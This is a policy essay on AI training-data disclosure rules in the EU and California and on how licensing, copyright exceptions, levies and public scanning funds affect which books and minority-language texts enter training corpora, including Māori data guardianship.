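The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

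Developers fill in a standard form, where they are supposed to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", but named no website. Its summary doesn't mention books, but it does disclose that OpenAI uses AI models to generate extra text where specialized training data is scarce, including in some languages. Speakers of a small language can't tell from the summary how much of the model's training text in their language came from people.

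The summary for Claude Opus 5 is slightly more specific about languages. Anthropic lists Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of languages with less text. But Korean has about 80 million speakers and Breton around 100,000, so readers can learn almost nothing from the list about how much text in either language the model was trained on.

Developers can disclose much more. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of Apertus, gives a total of 17 trillion tokens, names the main datasets and links to a full list. It reports no commercial licences. It also states that the amount of text in each of more than 1,000 languages follows how common that language is on the web. Anyone can therefore see that Apertus inherits the web's shortage of text in some languages, but disclosure doesn't correct that shortage.

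Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers must state on the form whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it they used. A company that trained mostly on licensed books would tick the same box as one that licensed a single magazine. The Commission says it kept some details out of the form to protect trade secrets.

Enforcement has produced more summaries, though not much more detail. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) had found 39 by early August 2026 and 80 by December. Only one of the first 39 was from a Chinese company, but AIAL has since found others from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they used, so publishers couldn't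 check whether their pages were included.

California's law, AB 2013, requires less. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and calls for a "high-level summary" of training data on twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The topics include who owns the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed them, but not which languages they are in. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law neither defines "high-level" nor provides a way to enforce compliance.

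The AI company xAI is trying to overturn California's training data transparency law, AB 2013. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI argues that information about data it obtained from others is now its own trade secret, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law only regulates commercial speech, because it requires companies to disclose facts that help customers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year.

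Disclosure changes what enters a corpus only indirectly, by giving people evidence they can use in a lawsuit or a negotiation. In Hungary, Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google, claiming among other things that Google had trained its Gemini models on the portals' articles. The Hungarian court referred questions about training to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In November 2026, an adviser to the CJEU recommended that it decline to answer them, partly because there was no proof that Google had trained on the articles (CJEU press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). A full list of the top 10% of domains would help a national newspaper in such a case, but it could easily omit a small Hungarian portal.

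### How a collective licence works

A publisher with 20 books can't afford to negotiate with a developer on its own. A collective licence spreads that cost in five steps:

1. Authors and publishers authorize an organization to license their works.
2. The organization gathers the works, or a list of them, in one place.
3. It sets a fee or negotiates one with developers. In Britain, a specialist court called the Copyright Tribunal can settle disputes over terms.
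4. Developers pay once for everything in the licence.
5. The organization deducts its costs and divides the rest among the rights holders.

How a licence treats non-members greatly affects its coverage. A voluntary licence leaves out anyone who hasn't joined, while an extended licence, like the one that lets people in Norway read scanned books online, includes them unless they withdraw.

How the money is divided also matters. Collecting societies have traditionally relied on surveys of which works people photocopy, but training leaves no comparable record. The societies could pay by title, by number of words or by how heavily the developer used each work. Payment by use would require training figures that the published summaries don't contain. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025), a guide from an American publishers' association, advises members to check an organization's administrative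 costs and how it divides the money before they sign up. It lists collective licences including one for AI training from CCC, an American licensing company, and one for books from Created by Humans.

### The British licence and the missing French one

Three British organizations have developed a voluntary licence for generative AI. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents authors, and the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) issues licences on behalf of both. PLS and ALCS agreed to the plan in April 2025. ALPSP (2025), an association of scholarly publishers, reported that the licence was meant for rights holders who can't negotiate directly. The CLA also told the UK Parliament that many creators could not yet reach the licensing market.

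CLA had hoped to launch its AI licensing scheme in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers could not join until March 2026. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the scheme accepts books, magazines, news and academic works, and that publishers needn't already belong to PLS. Publishers who opt in add their works to an online store. Developers pay for access, and the revenue goes to the rights holders, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*. The licence covers both training and retrieval, and publishers can still make their own deals.

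Demand for the British licence is uncertain. Publishers' Licensing Services' *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) cites $3.2 billion in known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023, but it names no developer that has bought the licence. It describes collective licensing as "a possible route" for publishers in one paragraph and as "already a workable, scalable model" in another. Without a buyer, small publishers can offer their books through the store but earn nothing from it, and the books stay out of training corpora.

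No collective organization licensed French books for AI as of 3 December 2026, according to The Publisher, which summarizes a report in the French book trade magazine ActuaLitté. Societies for music, drama and audiovisual works have already changed their statutes to cover AI. CFC, which licenses the copying of printed works, had promised proposals for books during 2026. Until CFC acts, large French publishing groups can bargain directly with OpenAI, but individual authors have almost no leverage.

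France has already tried including authors by default. A 2012 law let a collecting society, Sofia, license digital editions of out-of-print twentieth-century books unless the author objected within six months. The CJEU ruled against this in 2016 because the law didn't ensure that authors found out about it. In 2019, the EU allowed similar licences with stronger safeguards, but those for out-of-print books cover only non-commercial uses by libraries and other heritage institutions. Commercial developers therefore can't use them to fill the gap in mid-century books.

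### Who gains from collective terms

Collective licences make it possible for small publishers to take part, but they needn't pay them much. Suppose developers pay £10 million for a licence covering 500,000 books, and the organizations keep 10% for costs. Payment by title would come to:

(£10 million − £1 million) ÷ 500,000 = £18 per book

A press with 20 books would receive £360 to share with its authors, and a group with 50,000 books would receive £900,000. The small press would not lose money on lawyers, as it would in a separate deal, but £360 might not cover the work of preparing its files. Most of the money would still go to publishers that developers already deal with.

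The benefit to minority languages could be greater than the payments suggest, because a developer that buys the whole store gets the Welsh poetry along with the bestsellers. Publishers' Licensing Services lists multilingual and local-language material among the five types of text that developers want most. The organization has an interest in getting publishers to join, but its claim is plausible because developers have already scraped most of what is easy to find in English. A developer can still leave the poetry out of its training mixture.

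An organization could favour small languages by reserving part of the fund for them or by paying each publisher a minimum sum. Large members would receive less and might prefer to license their catalogues separately. Norway avoided this problem because the state was the buyer and made representative coverage a condition of the agreement.

### Exceptions with and without payment

A copyright exception removes the legal need to get permission from each author. Britain considered one that would have let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. The government dropped that plan in March 2026, Publishers Weekly reported. An older exception for text and data mining remains, but it covers only non-commercial research.

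The EU has had a broader exception since 2019. Article 4 of its copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner hasn't opted out. Courts haven't yet settled whether this includes training a language model. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, the adviser in the Like Company case, considers in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026) that training involves copying protected works, and he appears to think that the exception covers this copying. He calls his views on such hypothetical questions provisional, and the judges don't have to follow him.

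He takes a stricter view of retrieval. According to the CJEU, he advises that a chatbot that fetches press articles to answer questions can, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights. If the judges agree on both points, European publishers will be in a stronger position to charge for retrieval than for training. News sites could then earn more, but retrieval doesn't change what a model has learned about their region or language.

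Japan permits training more broadly. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including companies, copy a work for data analysis and other purposes that don't involve enjoying what the work expresses. Copyright owners have no general right to opt out or to be paid. The exception doesn't cover copying that would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, such as, according to official guidance, copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A Japanese developer may therefore scan a novel it has bought and use it for training without a license, so it has reason to license mainly what it can't otherwise get, such as clean files or paywalled archives.

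Several groups want the EU to keep an exception but require payment for it. *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from the European think tank Open Future, argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the content that developers train on, because deals are between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. It proposes a collective payment tied to training. The French AI company Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also supports a levy, but would put the money into a general fund for open information and give individual creators no right to payment.

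The table compares how each rule treats a book that a commercial developer has bought.

| Rule | May the developer scan it and train on it? | If the author can't be found |
|---|---|---|
| UK law now | Only with permission | The book is left out |
| EU exception, if it covers training | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | The book can go in, without payment |
| Japanese exception | Yes, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | The book can go in, without payment |
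| EU exception with a levy (proposed) | Yes, with payment into a fund | The book can go in, and the fund could hold the author's share |

How a rule treats missing authors matters especially for older books. Few novels from the 1950s carry a notice about AI, and many of their authors have died. A rule that requires permission keeps most of these books out, while an opt-out rule lets most of them in. But an opt-out rule could keep most new books out, because large publishers can add an opt-out to their whole catalogue at once.

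The design of a levy would also influence which books a developer chooses. A developer that owes a fixed share of its revenue can add a little-read memoir for only the cost of buying and scanning it. A fee for each work would give the developer a reason to drop the memoir and keep books that more customers might ask about.

In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) argues that every rule on training trades off rights holders' income against developers' access. Biga favours the EU's opt-out as a compromise and notes that copyright can still protect creators against a finished model's outputs. That protection does little for most authors, since models rarely reproduce obscure books word for word. These authors would lose out to a model that can answer questions about a book's subject without quoting it.

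EU law could change soon. The European Parliament voted for new rules on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026, but only the Commission can propose a law (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission consulted on copyright and AI from 29 September to 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). By 3 December, thirteen member states led by Germany had called for a revision that would require AI companies to pay creators (Satellifacts, *UE / Droit d'auteur*, 2026).

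A weakness of any national rule is that a developer can train its model in a country with looser laws. Open Future would base its mechanism partly on EU market-access law, which could make payment a condition of selling a model in Europe, wherever it was trained.

### Public money for scanning

None of these legal changes would itself get books scanned, and most libraries are short of money and staff for scanning. Biga argues that restrictions on data mining make it impossible or too risky to digitize local archives, and so prevent countries from building models that understand their own culture. This may be true of a company that plans to train on the scans, but it doesn't explain why libraries haven't scanned more. EU law already lets them copy works in their collections to preserve them, and Norway's national library scanned nearly every Norwegian book before anyone proposed an AI licence.

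This comparison of the measures uses the earlier invented example of languages A and B, in which libraries held six times as many titles in A. The pass rates stay the same except in rows where the measure changes them.

| Change | Titles in A | Titles in B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108,000 | 12,000 | 10% |
| An exception clears every scanned book | 270,000 | 30,000 | 10% |
| A collective licence clears every scanned book in A, but no more in B | 270,000 | 12,000 | 4% |
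| Public money scans every library book in B | 108,000 | 24,000 | 18% |
| Public money buys and scans 200,000 books in B that libraries lack | 108,000 | 60,000 | 36% |

The exception gives language B 18,000 more titles, which could noticeably improve a model's knowledge of it, but leaves the balance between the languages unchanged. The one-sided licence, which could arise if publishers in B have no organization to join, makes B's share smaller. Buying missing books helps B most. Buying 200,000 books would cost $9 million at $45 each, the highest estimate of what Anthropic paid for a scanned book. The real cost would be higher, because someone would have to find the books in local shops and private homes.

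A government that pays for scanning also has to decide who may use the results. Britain is testing the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where holders of digital cultural material can license it. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK to launch AI copyright license market* that a pilot would begin at the end of January 2026. Selling access could pay for more scanning, but developers would buy the collections with the most commercial value first, and a small laboratory might not be able to afford them. Releasing the material for free, which the Boston Public Library made a condition of working with OpenAI, avoids both problems, but the public or a donor then has to pay for everything.

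The EU directive has a separate exception for research organizations and heritage institutions, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. But Creative Commons says the law should make clear that these institutions may share the datasets they build. If they can't, each university might have to assemble the same corpus itself.

### Communities that set their own terms

The case for more scanning and wider exceptions rests on the assumption that people want their writing in a model, but some communities want a say in that first. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has built its own language technology for this reason. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences. Roughly 2,500 people contributed about 300 hours of speech in ten days, which Te Hiku used to build software that transcribes Māori.

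Te Hiku has refused to hand the recordings over to large technology companies. It shares data under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, and acts as the data's guardian rather than its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data must ask, and the benefits must go back to Māori. Its staff have argued that Māori, whom colonial schools punished for speaking their language, shouldn't have to buy it back from a foreign company.

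Copyright normally belongs to an individual or a company and eventually expires, whereas guardianship under such a licence belongs to a community and has no end date. Nineteenth-century newspapers in Māori are in the public domain, as are sacred stories that a missionary wrote down and published in 1850, so a developer can train on them without asking anyone. A government that pays to scan such texts could ask the community first and leave some out of a public release.

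The licence also can't control what is already online. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on more than 1,000 hours of audio labelled as Māori, over three times what Te Hiku had collected with permission. Te Hiku publicly questioned where the audio had come from and what right OpenAI had to use it. A fuller disclosure law would have required OpenAI to say where it got the audio.

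If a community withholds its writing from AI training, a general-purpose model will still answer questions about the community, using whatever travellers, officials and foreign scholars wrote. Young people learning the community's language may use that model every day because it is free and does many other things. But a community that agrees to training can't easily remove its text from a finished model.

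Some arrangements fall between full release and refusal. A community could let a model retrieve its texts but not train on them, so that the model quotes them with their source and loses access if the agreement ends. It could license everyday speech and news but withhold ceremonies and family histories. It could also train its own model, as Te Hiku did for speech, though a community with few speakers would probably have to start from a larger model whose training data it didn't choose.

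Each of these arrangements needs someone to decide on the community's behalf, and members may disagree. A poet may want the widest possible audience, while an elder of the same tribe considers the poet's sources private. Te Hiku can base its authority on the tribes it belongs to and the speakers who chose to contribute, but many language communities have no comparable body. A developer that wanted permission to use their writing might not know whom to ask, and could either train on whatever is online or leave the language out.
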